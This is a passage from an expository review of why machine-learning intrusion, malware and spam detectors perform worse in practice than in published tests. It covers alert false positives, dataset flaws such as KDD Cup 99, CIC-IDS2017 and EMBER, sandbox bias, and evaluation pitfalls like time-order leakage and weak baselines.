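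Letting the software respond automatically would save this time, but false positives would then do more harm. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, describe the theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target in 2013. Target's $1.6 million malware detector raised an alarm, which staff in Bangalore passed to the security centre in Minneapolis, but the centre took no action. The detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because false alarms have taught most centres not to trust automatic decisions that could disrupt the business. They suspect that distrust also contributed to the inaction in Minneapolis, though Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, describe the reasons for it as unknown.

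### What false alarms do to the people who check them

Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore every alarm. There were no experiments on this in computer security at the time, so Axelsson relied on research into power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

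*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports a test in which people recruited at a US university, mainly from computing mailing lists and security courses, played junior analysts. They judged "impossible travel" alarms, in which someone logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. One group of 25 people saw 25 real and 25 false alarms, and a second group of 26 saw 7 real and 43 false ones. The median precision of their escalations, meaning the share of escalated alarms that were real, was 80 percent in the first group and 33 percent in the second. The second group's median time for the task was about 40 percent longer. The share of real attacks that people caught did not differ significantly between the groups.

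Most of the fall in precision follows from the base rate rather than from worse judgement. The group averages imply that people who saw equal numbers of real and false alarms escalated about a fifth of the false ones. Someone who escalated the same share of 43 false alarms and caught real attacks at the same rate would have a precision of about 39 percent. Both groups classified about three quarters of the alarms correctly. A person who triages alerts is a second detector, so the same formula applies to their decisions.

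The session took less than an hour, and nobody learned which answers were right. The experiment therefore cannot show whether analysts stop believing alarms after months of false ones, which was Axelsson's real concern.

Professional analysts also make mistakes when they triage alarms. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts six cases built from real alarms in their own security operations centre, and the analysts made the correct decision 83 percent of the time. Six cases at one centre are too few to establish a general error rate, but they show that a human check does not remove every false alarm or keep every real one.

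### Alerts in a working centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured what Axelsson had to assume. They obtained 115.6 million network alerts from the security centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, covering most of the period from April 2018 to July 2022. The alerts came from rules running on Zeek, an open-source network monitoring tool. They also had the centre's investigation reports, so they could match alerts to attacks that had succeeded.

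For the 578 days from December 2020 to July 2022, they sorted the alerts by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attacks that failed | about 3.9 million | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | about 7.1 million | 48.9% |
| Not established | about 3.4 million | 23.7% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. Security companies that the centre had hired to test its defences caused 2.7 million of these alerts. Another 2.6 million were mostly notices that the monitoring tool had failed to log something, and 1.4 million came from partner organisations' websites running on the centre's addresses.

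Even the 1,114 alerts from successful attacks overstate how often the centre was breached, because they came from only three incidents. In one, an attacker got into a database that had an account without a password and used the machine to scan other computers, which set off 1,101 alerts. The other two produced 13 alerts between them.

The centre automatically handled about 45 percent of the alerts, mostly by blocking the addresses responsible. That left about 13,764 a day for a team of nine. If all nine spent eight hours every day on nothing else, each would have about 19 seconds per alert.

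Even with all these alerts, the centre could miss an intruder. Users or other outside parties and tools, rather than the network alerts, revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks it recorded over the whole period. In the database incident, the first alert came two minutes after the break-in, when the scanning started. An analyst recognised the attack about three and a half hours later, on a day when the centre received 17,839 alerts.

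The precision of these alerts is about 0.01 percent if only successful attacks count as true positives, and at least 27 percent if failed attempts count too. Someone testing whether a rule detects hostile traffic might prefer the higher figure, but an analyst looking for an intruder would care more about the lower one.

Yang and colleagues stress that the centre they studied cannot represent all others. It protects an unusually open research network, where legitimate connections may come from anywhere in the world. The researchers also had only the network alerts, so the security team's total workload was larger than those alerts show.

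### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues first surveyed 20 people who worked in security centres. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres, most of them in the UK.

The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measured rate. Other interviewees also complained about the volume of alerts, but several distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from benign triggers. As an example of a benign trigger, one described rules that flag outdated versions of Java. The rules work correctly, but they produce many alerts because many companies knowingly run old versions. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most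 of the supposed false positives were benign triggers.

Better pattern recognition alone will not remove benign triggers. A scan by a hired tester can look exactly like a scan by a criminal, and the difference is a contract that the detector has no access to. A detector that analyzes only the traffic will flag both scans or neither, so its false positive rate cannot fall below a certain level unless someone supplies the missing information, such as a list of the tester's addresses.

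### Rules flood analysts too

These findings make it harder to blame false alarms for the distrust of learned detectors. Yang and colleagues measured alerts from rules, and only two of the 20 people Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed used machine-learning tools. Axelsson's formula applies equally to rules and learned models.

Detection rules can produce an extremely large number of alerts for each reported incident. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) examined about 30 million Suricata alerts that a commercial security centre's rules had generated at two customers over 390 days. The centre reported 42 incidents in that time, or about one for every 700,000 alerts. Its analysts saw fewer alerts than this, because the total includes those from rules the centre had already suppressed. The centre also did not count most failed attacks as incidents.

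A small share of the rules produced most of the alerts, while the vast majority never fired. The rules that contributed most to finding incidents looked for specific known signs of an attack, such as a particular malicious address. Broader rules, which should catch more variants, created significantly more unnecessary work. Rule writers could often improve a noisy rule by adding exceptions, limiting how often it fired or making it distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

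An operator can therefore find the few rules that cause most of the false alarms and repair them one at a time, though this does not always work. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm, and the centre could not safely turn the rule off. The analyst still knew exactly why the alarm went off. Both kinds of detector raise many false alarms because the base rate of attacks is low, but teams tolerate them from rules partly because rules are easier to repair.

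### Are false positives the main complaint?

Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners were much less worried about false positives than academics had assumed. They interviewed 18 analysts and managers from six industries, and 15 said false positives were not a major issue in their centres. Only 12.5 percent of the analysts and 20 percent of the managers reported a problem with high false positive rates. Far more, 71 percent of analysts and 60 percent of managers, complained that they could not see all the devices on their networks.

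Alahmadi and colleagues designed their interviews partly to explore this contradiction. The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers may resolve some of it, because an analyst who considers an alert about old Java software correct but useless might not report it as a false positive. Moosmann and colleagues point out that researchers do not agree on what the term means either. Both sets of interviews were also small, and neither used a random sample.

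Tuning is another likely reason. Everyone Kokulu and colleagues interviewed corrected false positives by hand as they came up, and one manager said that eliminating all of them was possible but would mean missing some real attacks. In *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) found the same priorities among 17 professionals who develop or revise detection rules. These professionals judged rules mainly by the number of alerts and false positives produced, so they were mostly managing analysts' workload. None named replacing rules with machine learning as an important improvement.

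A centre can therefore have few complaints about false positives because it has already removed the rules that caused them. However, Vermeer and colleagues found almost no process for learning from missed attacks, so a team that turns off a noisy rule will immediately see fewer alerts but may never find out which attacks the rule would have caught.

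## How research data differs from what a security team sees

To build a dataset, researchers collect traffic, files or messages, label each item as malicious or harmless, and reduce it to features that a program can learn from. Each step can make detection easier on the dataset than in practice. Privacy concerns keep most real traffic and mail out of public collections, the most obvious cases get the most reliable labels, and the features that are easiest to extract may reveal little about what an attacker did. Researchers can also make errors when they split and score the data, but a dataset can mislead them even if they make none.

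### Simulated traffic

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced the best-known intrusion detection data for DARPA's evaluations in 1998 and 1999. It simulated the traffic of a US Air Force base, using programs to imitate the users and most of the machines, and ran scripted attacks against a handful of real computers. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, attributes the use of simulated traffic to privacy and the sensitivity of data about real intrusions. Simulation also makes labelling easy, because the experimenters know which traffic is an attack. For the 1999 evaluation, they could supply two weeks of training traffic without any attacks, according to the laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*. Anomaly detectors need such traffic to learn what is normal, but the owner of a working network can never be sure that its traffic is free of attacks.

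The laboratory said its simulated traffic resembled samples from Air Force bases, but McHugh found no published evidence that a detector would raise as many false alarms on it as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of odd but legitimate data, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and nothing in the published descriptions suggested that the simulation included them. McHugh also estimated that the simulated base, with its "hundreds" of workstations, produced only a few tens of kilobits per second, while one building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged around 500. The mix of attacks was also unrealistic, because the laboratory used similar numbers of each main type, although scans and probes were by far the most common on real networks.

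McHugh argued that the evaluators should have shown that these faults did not change the results, but he did not show that they did. Mahoney and Chan (2003) then tested the data directly in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*. They wrote a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte of each packet that opened a connection to the base and raised an alarm if that byte had a value not seen in training. The best version, which checked the third byte of the sender's network address, found 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms. That would have put it among the top systems in the original evaluation.

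Mahoney and Chan compared the attack-free simulated traffic with traffic from a university department's server to find out why this worked:

| Different values seen | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of outside machines opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live field (limits how many routers a packet may cross) | 9 | 177 |
| Window size field (how much data the sender will accept) | 7 | 523 |
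| Names of browsers and other web software | 5 | 807 |

The real sample was four to five times as large, which is not enough to explain differences of this size. In the simulation, almost any new address belonged to an attacker, but a real web server gets new visitors all day. When Mahoney and Chan mixed the server's traffic into the simulated traffic and ran their detector again, the version that had found 79 attacks found none. The training data now included thousands of real visitors, so it probably contained every value of that byte, leaving no new values for the detector to flag.

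Other clues came from the laboratory's equipment. Many hostile packets had a time-to-live value one lower than the background traffic, probably because the experimenters had generated the two on different machines. A learned detector could use this difference to score well without learning anything about attacks.

The mixed data were not fully realistic either. The real traffic came from one server and contained at least 33 suspicious web requests. But when Mahoney and Chan ran five serious anomaly detectors on the mixture, they found fewer attacks, and the reasons for the detections usually made more sense.

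### Two datasets made from test networks

The 1999 KDD Cup reused the 1998 DARPA traffic, converted into records that each describe one connection with 41 features, such as the number of failed logins and the number of connections to the same machine in the previous two seconds. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues note in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that this conversion removed the clues Mahoney and Chan had found, because none of the 41 features uses them. But the conversion also made many records identical, so 78 percent of the roughly 4.9 million training records were duplicates.

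Most of the duplicates were attacks. Flooding attacks open vast numbers of nearly identical connections, and two such attacks made up more than 71 percent of the test records. As a result, about 80 percent of the records in each part of the dataset are attacks, compared with only 20 in a million in Axelsson's example. A program that flagged every record in the dataset would be about 80 percent accurate.

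To see how hard the records were, Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven standard learning methods on three random samples each. 98 percent of the training records and 87 percent of the test records were labelled correctly by all 21 classifiers. Researchers who compared methods on this dataset were therefore mostly comparing them on the small remainder. Duplicates could also lower a method's score unfairly. One classifier's accuracy was only 65 percent, largely because it mislabelled a single record that appeared many times.

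Tavallaee and colleagues made a new version, NSL-KDD, by removing the duplicates and choosing more of the difficult records. It is better for comparing methods, but it still describes simulated traffic from 1998, and they acknowledged that it may not represent real networks. Researchers also kept using the original, and twenty years after the competition, Siddique, Akhtar and colleagues (2019) expressed concern in *KDD Cup 99 Data Sets* about how many recent studies still relied on it.

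CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, was meant to provide newer traffic and attacks. It contains raw recordings from a test network and tables of "flows", each summarising the packets of one connection. Every flow has a label, either benign or the type of attack that produced it, according to FKIE-CAD's catalogue entry, *CIC IDS2017*.

Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, retraced how the institute had made these tables and found faults in the traffic, the flows, the features and the labels. One fault was that the institute's software closed a flow after the first packet marked FIN, although a connection normally ends with two, one from each side. The remaining packets could then be counted as a separate flow. The researchers repaired the software and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20 percent of the original traces.

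A year later, *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) reported many further errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, including mistakes in how the creators had staged the attacks. According to the paper, such mistakes are likely because network traffic is so large and varied that preparing a dataset takes a lot of manual work. A classifier trained on the faulty tables may learn to recognise quirks of the software that produced them, which won't appear in the same form on any security team's network.

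### Why organisations seldom share real traffic

Many researchers use real traffic but rarely publish it. Abt and Baier, in *Are We Missing Labels?*, reviewed 106 network security papers published at four leading conferences between 2009 and 2013. Of these, 93 used real traffic, and in 65 cases the researchers had compiled or labelled a dataset themselves. Only 5 of the 93 papers came with a public release of the data.

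Abt and Baier suggested three likely reasons why researchers withhold their data. Traffic recordings contain network addresses, passwords and private messages, and most countries' privacy laws restrict their publication. Companies that lend data to researchers often require non-disclosure agreements, because a leak could drive away customers or damage their reputation. Researchers also have a reason to keep a good dataset to themselves, since it may have taken years to collect and gives them an advantage over competitors. Abt and Baier did not survey the researchers who had withheld data, because they doubted that the answers would let them distinguish legal obstacles from competitive motives.

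An organisation can anonymise its traffic before releasing it, usually by changing the network addresses and deleting the contents of the packets. But researchers label traffic partly by looking up its addresses in lists of known malicious machines, which they can't do once the addresses have changed. Without the contents, they also can't find attacks hidden in a web request or a message. Even the Suricata rule described earlier wouldn't work, because it searches for a word in the requested web address, which is deleted with the rest of the contents.

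### Labels from antivirus agreement

Malicious files are easy to obtain. One free collection, VirusShare, had more than 40 million by 2025. Harmless programs are harder to redistribute, because most belong to companies that have not given permission. EMBER, an influential malware dataset first released in 2018, therefore contains features extracted from 1.1 million Windows programs, along with identifying codes, but not the programs themselves. Researchers who use only the published data are limited to the features it includes.

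No one can examine a million programs by hand, so researchers usually take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. Researchers label a file malicious if many products flag it and harmless if none do, and they often discard files on which the products disagree. *Mind the Gap* (Smith, Carbajal and colleagues, 2020) objects that discarding these files leaves the most obvious examples of each class. Since many antivirus products rely on signatures, a model trained on their verdicts may mostly learn to imitate signatures.

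The first EMBER model detected 98.2 percent of malicious files at a 1 percent false positive rate, and a later one detected 99.4 percent. Smith and colleagues take such high scores as a sign that the dataset is too easy. EMBER's creators also thought the files were easy to classify and made a later version harder.

Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured how discarding disputed files affects test results. They used programs that an antivirus company had recorded on its customers' computers, and called a program borderline if 1 to 19 products on VirusTotal flagged it. Borderline programs made up 28 percent of their test set. Removing them made the test easier and raised the detection rate of one unchanged model from 49.5 to 66.9 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate.

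If researchers keep borderline files, some of the labels will be wrong. Roblox, a popular game platform, contributed 19 programs to the training data, and 6 of them were labeled malware because more than five antivirus products had flagged them. All 29 of its programs in the test data were labeled harmless. As a result, the model gave Roblox programs much higher malware scores than it gave most harmless software. An antivirus company can ask a specialist to settle such cases, but academics who depend on VirusTotal usually have to choose between an easy dataset and one with some wrong labels.

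### Features that describe form

Many malware datasets describe the file itself, using features such as its size, sections, byte values and the libraries it names. Software can extract these quickly without running the file. Recording what the program does when it runs takes much longer, and the results are harder to turn into a list of numbers. Smith and colleagues found that the standard datasets consist overwhelmingly of features that describe the file, even though researchers often promise that machine learning will recognise malicious behaviour.

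In a study by Raman, seven features were enough to detect 98.6 percent of malware with a false positive rate of 5.7 percent. One was the size of a section that holds debugging information, and another was the program's version number. An attacker could change either without changing what the malware does. The harmless files in the study had also come with Windows, so the features may have separated Microsoft's programs from everyone else's.

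Features taken from a file without running it can still be useful. Antivirus products catch a lot of malware by checking files before they run, when there is no behaviour to examine. But a high score does not show whether a model has learned to recognise malware or the sources from which the researchers got their files.

Smith and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their own work on the Windows registry, a database of settings that can also hold commands for the computer to run when it starts. Malware often adds an entry there so that it runs again after a restart. The researchers collected about 136,000 different registry entries from a corporate network over roughly two years, and another 200 by running malware in a sandbox, then trained a model to tell the malicious entries from the harmless ones.

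Research papers often report a detector's performance as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two malicious items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The malicious item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

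At first, Smith and colleagues labelled an entry harmless if it appeared on many of the company's computers, and malicious if the malware had changed it. The model's AUC was 0.99, which they found suspiciously high. The widespread entries mostly belonged to Windows itself and to drivers, while the malicious ones mostly involved users' folders and ordinary programs. To see how much this difference helped the model, they tried a crude test that flagged any entry containing none of the words "windows", "system" or "program", and it had an AUC of 0.85.

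They then labelled every entry that the malware had not changed as harmless, whether it was common or rare:

| Harmless examples | AUC of the model | AUC of the keyword test |
|---|---|---|
| Only entries found on many computers | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| All entries the malware had not changed | 0.96 | 0.53 |

For a test with a yes-or-no result, the AUC is (1 + detection rate − false positive rate) / 2, so an AUC of 0.85 means the detection rate was 70 percentage points above the false positive rate. After the relabelling, the difference was 6 points. The harmless examples now presumably included many rare entries from ordinary programs, which the keyword test could not distinguish from malware.

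The model's score fell slightly, but the new result was much better evidence that it had learned something useful, because it now did far better than the crude test. Smith and colleagues still considered 0.96 too optimistic. They had only 200 entries from malware, and malware also runs legitimate software to avoid attention, so some of those entries may not be malicious in themselves. Some of the new labels could also be wrong if anyone had broken into the company's computers during the two years.

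### Programs behave differently outside the sandbox

Data on how programs behave can still differ from what a security team sees if researchers record it in the wrong place. They usually run each program in a sandbox and save a trace, a list of what the program did to files, settings and other programs. Antivirus software on a customer's computer has to judge a program by what it does there, because sending the program to a sandbox first would take too long.

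Kaya and colleagues had access to about a million traces from customers' computers in more than 100 countries, recorded in the first half of 2018. The traces came from roughly 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs, none of which the antivirus company had been able to classify before they ran. They compared these with traces of other programs from two commercial sandboxes, using three published types of model. The best results were as follows:

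| Training traces | Test traces | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | about 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | about 49% |

Part of the fall occurred because signatures and other quick checks had already dealt with the easy programs, leaving those that were harder to classify. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware families in a sandbox test to match that on customers' computers, the detection rate fell from 93 to 63 percent, even though all the traces came from a sandbox. Some harmless programs were also hard to classify. The model often gave high malware scores to updates for Microsoft's own antivirus software, which make sensitive changes to a computer.

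The sandboxes themselves were another cause. In one of them, a file name connected with the music service Spotify appeared in 3 percent of the traces, all of them from malware. The name probably came from an application installed on that sandbox. On customers' computers, the same name appeared only with harmless programs. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such misleading clues. Many malicious programs also stop early if they detect a sandbox, so models learned to associate very short traces with malware, a pattern that did not hold on customers' computers. Harmless programs also behaved differently in the sandboxes. For example, a Roblox program that waits for the user to click something never started a game in either sandbox.

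The 49 percent covers only programs that had already passed the earlier checks, so it is not the detection rate of a whole antivirus product. The data come from one company in 2018, and the final test had only about 400 malicious programs. The researchers also used test results to choose the best versions of each model, which would inflate the figures. Special training methods helped only a little, raising 17 percent to 22 and 49 percent to 52. Moving from sandbox traces to customers' traces helped much more, but few academics can obtain the customers' traces.

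### What EMBER2024 changed

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to the EMBER dataset, a collection of more than 3.2 million Windows, Linux and Android programs and PDF documents first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The team rechecked each file's antivirus results at least 30 days after its first submission, which gave antivirus companies time to correct early mistakes. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and harmless if none did, and discarded the rest.

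They also added a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal had detected at first. Their basic model had an AUC of 0.997 on the ordinary test files, but this fell to 0.954 when they replaced the malicious test files with the challenge set. This means that a harmless file outscored a malicious one in 4.6 percent of pairs, up from 0.3 percent.

The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision over all detection rates, fell much further, from 0.997 to 0.572. Joyce and colleagues take this as evidence that the model struggles with evasive malware. But some of the drop occurs because precision depends on the share of files that are malicious. That share is half in the ordinary test and only about 2 percent in the challenge test, so a model that was equally good at both tasks would still have had lower precision in the challenge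 test.

EMBER2024 therefore includes some, but not all, of the difficult files that earlier datasets lacked. It still leaves out files that between one and four products flagged. A malicious file that every product continued to miss would count as harmless, and the challenge set contains only files that the antivirus industry eventually caught. The dataset's features also still describe the form of a file. It does have behaviour labels, taken from the names that antivirus products give to malware, but the basic models' precision averaged only about 10 percent across 92 of these labels.

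Joyce and colleagues again could not release the files, so they published software that anyone with suitable access can use to download them from VirusTotal. They also released the programs that built the dataset, so others can make a newer version when this one is out of date.

### Public spam and private mail

Spam is easy to collect and publish, but legitimate mail is as private as network traffic. Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on a few people's own folders, and Graham used his own mail. To build a public collection, researchers had to use unusual sources, such as the internal mail of the collapsed energy company Enron, which a US regulator had published during an investigation. They still needed recent spam from somewhere else, so a filter might learn to distinguish the two sources rather than spam from legitimate mail.

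The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research competitions that NIST organises, tested spam filters on private mail without releasing it. Its spam track ran from 2005 to 2007. Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam, who organised the track in 2005, defined a few commands that every filter had to accept, including one to classify a message and one to learn from a correction. The twelve groups that took part that year ran their filters on the public collections themselves and also submitted the programs. The organisers arranged for these to run on three private collections and gave the participants only the results.

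The test presented messages one at a time in the order they arrived. After each verdict, it gave the filter the right answer, as if the user had immediately corrected every mistake. Few users do this, and the later tracks also tested filters that received their corrections late. To label the Enron mail, the organisers used several filters and had people decide the cases on which the filters disagreed, the kind that malware researchers often discard.

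Under this arrangement, participants could not read the private messages their filters had misclassified, so they could not easily find out what had gone wrong. The private mail also came from only a few sources, whose owners were willing to let strangers' software process it.

A company could run researchers' intrusion detectors on its own traffic in much the same way, but it would have trouble scoring them. People can recognise most spam by reading it, but a network's owner usually can't tell which connections were attacks without an investigation. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied kept investigation reports, but it may still have missed some attacks. If a detector flagged something the centre had never investigated, nobody could say whether it was a false alarm or a real attack.

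### How much do the data explain?

Unrealistic data explain much of why detectors do worse in use than in published tests. The one-byte detector and the sandbox experiments are particularly good evidence, because in both cases researchers changed only the data and most of the detections disappeared.

It is harder to blame a lack of good public data for keeping learned detectors out of intrusion detection, because spam filters and antivirus products used them without such data. Graham's filter was in use before the TREC spam track began, and IBM put a neural network into its antivirus product more than twenty years before EMBER. Their developers had their own examples, with labels they could trust. Mail providers now have far more, because users correct the filters' mistakes. Antivirus companies collect files and traces from their customers' computers, and although labelling is harder for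 them, they can pay specialists to do it.

A company that wants to train an intrusion detector has representative data in its own traffic, which it can use without publishing. But it lacks labels, especially for successful attacks. Even with anomaly detection, which was supposed to make those labels unnecessary, a team still needs them to find out whether the detector works, and someone has to investigate whatever it flags.

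Better data would not change the low base rate of attacks. With perfectly representative data, though, researchers could find out before anyone installed a detector that most of its alerts would be false.

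## How test design inflates reported accuracy

Even with a good dataset, a researcher must decide which items to train on, what to compare the detector with and how to count its successes. Each decision can raise the reported score without improving the detector. Readers may not notice, because every number in the paper can be correct.

### Ten common mistakes

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes ten pitfalls in research on learned security tools. Rieck, who set out the five requirements for such tools in 2011, was a co-author.

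| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the detector would meet in use |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice, such as test items or later data |
| Spurious correlations | The model separates the classes by something unrelated to the attack |
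| Biased parameter selection | Researchers use the test data to choose settings such as the threshold |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers do not compare the method with simple or established ones |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The reported figure hides errors that matter in use |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers interpret error rates without considering how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in a laboratory and do not discuss the practical limits |
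| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attackers who target the model itself |

The team then looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, published over about ten years. Two reviewers read each paper and resolved any doubt in its favor. Sampling bias affected 27 of the papers at least partly, and data snooping affected 22. Lab-only evaluations, inappropriate threat models and inappropriate performance measures each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and only 22 percent of the instances were discussed in the papers.

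The base-rate fallacy was fully present in only three of the 30 papers, and spurious correlations in only six, but the reviewers often could not rule out spurious correlations because many papers did not try to explain the model's decisions. The papers were chosen to cover many topics, so these figures are not estimates for the whole field. When Arp and colleagues wrote to 135 of the researchers who wrote them, all 49 who replied agreed that at least one pitfall might affect their own paper.

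Accuracy can hide the effect of a biased sample. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, a mixture that researchers can easily get by sampling public collections. They trained and tested DREBIN, a well-known Android malware detector, on this mixture, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play. The detection rate fell from 96.4 to 84.6 percent, which means that DREBIN missed about 154 of every 1,000 malicious apps instead of 36, but accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent. In the first experiment, one of the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app was the address "play.google.com", so DREBIN had partly learned to recognise the store.

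### Training on the future

Researchers often test classifiers by cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they shuffle the data, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until they have tested on every part. The method works well if the data do not change over time. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling spreads each family across the ten parts. The training data therefore usually include relatives of the malware in the test, including some that appeared later. In real use, the classifier would also encounter families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

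Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and detection rate (D) in one number:

F1 = 2 × P × D / (P + D)

The paper "TESSERACT" tested two published Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, first with cross-validation and then by training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years. It also varied the share of malware, treating 10 percent as realistic because estimates for Android ranged from about 6 to 19 percent of apps. MaMaDroid's best published score was an F1 of 0.99, from a test in which 86 percent of the apps were malware. F1 combines precision and recall, and a low value of either pulls it down.

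| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| In time order, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| In time order, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

In each row, the training data had the same share of malware as the test data. The tests with 90 percent malware are weak evidence that time order hardly matters, because a program that flagged every app in such a test would have a precision of 0.9 and a detection rate of 1, for an F1 of about 0.95. DREBIN's 0.94 is no better than that. With 10 percent malware, flagging everything would score only 0.18, so the test can be used to tell a useful detector from a useless one.

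Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three constraints on a fair test:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. The harmless and malicious items in each test period must come from the same time. Otherwise a classifier can separate them by age, for instance by noticing Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written.
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in actual use. Researchers may still change the share in the training data if this improves the detector.

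The third constraint requires a separate estimate of the share of malware for each task. Malware is a minority of Android apps, but some studies of desktop software downloads found that most were malicious.

They also proposed a measure called area under time (AUT), which summarises how well a detector holds up as its training gets older. The researcher divides the test data into N periods, usually months, and calculates the F1 score for each. If *f*ₖ is the score in period *k*, then:

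AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × the sum of (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁) / 2, for *k* from 1 to N − 1

Suppose detector A scores 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 in four successive months, while detector B scores 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. Averaging each pair of consecutive months gives 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45 for A, so its AUT is 1.85 / 3, or about 0.62. B's is 2.025 / 3, or about 0.68. A would score higher in a test that covered only the first month, but B is better over the whole period. A team that could retrain its detector every month might still prefer A.

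The real detectors also changed rank when tested in time order. MaMaDroid had the best top score in the original papers, ahead of DREBIN and a third detector that used deep learning. Over 24 months in time order, it came last with an AUT of 0.32. The deep-learning detector scored 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, although DREBIN was ahead for the first few months. A flawed test can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong method as well as to expect too much of it.

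Spam researchers had respected time order much earlier, both in Sahami and colleagues' 1998 tests and in the TREC spam track.

A test can meet the three constraints and still give misleading results. *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested five detectors on two Android datasets that covered the same years and met all three constraints. Every detector scored consistently higher on one of them. That dataset required 15 antivirus detections to label an app as malware, while the other required 4, so its malware may have been more obvious.

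The dates can also mislead, because researchers often used the one recorded inside an app's file, which may be much earlier than the app's release. When Chow and colleagues instead sorted one dataset by the date a collector had found each app in a store, the performance of all five detectors declined more over time than it had with the recorded dates. Results also depended on the year chosen for training, a problem they call "temporal luck". A researcher who reports only one split may have picked a year after which malware happened to change little.

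### A one-feature rival

Researchers may also compare a new method only with other complicated ones. Kitsune, a machine-learned network intrusion detector, calculates 115 features for each packet and passes them through 13 small neural networks. Its developers tested it on a two-hour recording in which Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras, spread through a small network.

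Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with the boxplot method, an ordinary statistical test for outliers. They counted the packets in each ten-second window and calculated the lower and upper quartiles, Q1 and Q3, of the counts before the attack. They flagged packets when the count was below Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1). With quartiles of 100 and 140, for example, counts below 40 or above 200 would raise an alarm. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, this method detected 99.6 percent of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2 percent.

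The boxplot method did well because the attack in the recording generated a very large amount of traffic. Since such a simple method can pass this test, passing it is no reason to prefer a complicated one. Arp and colleagues did not suggest that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where it might account for only a tiny share of the traffic.

### Shortcuts inside network models

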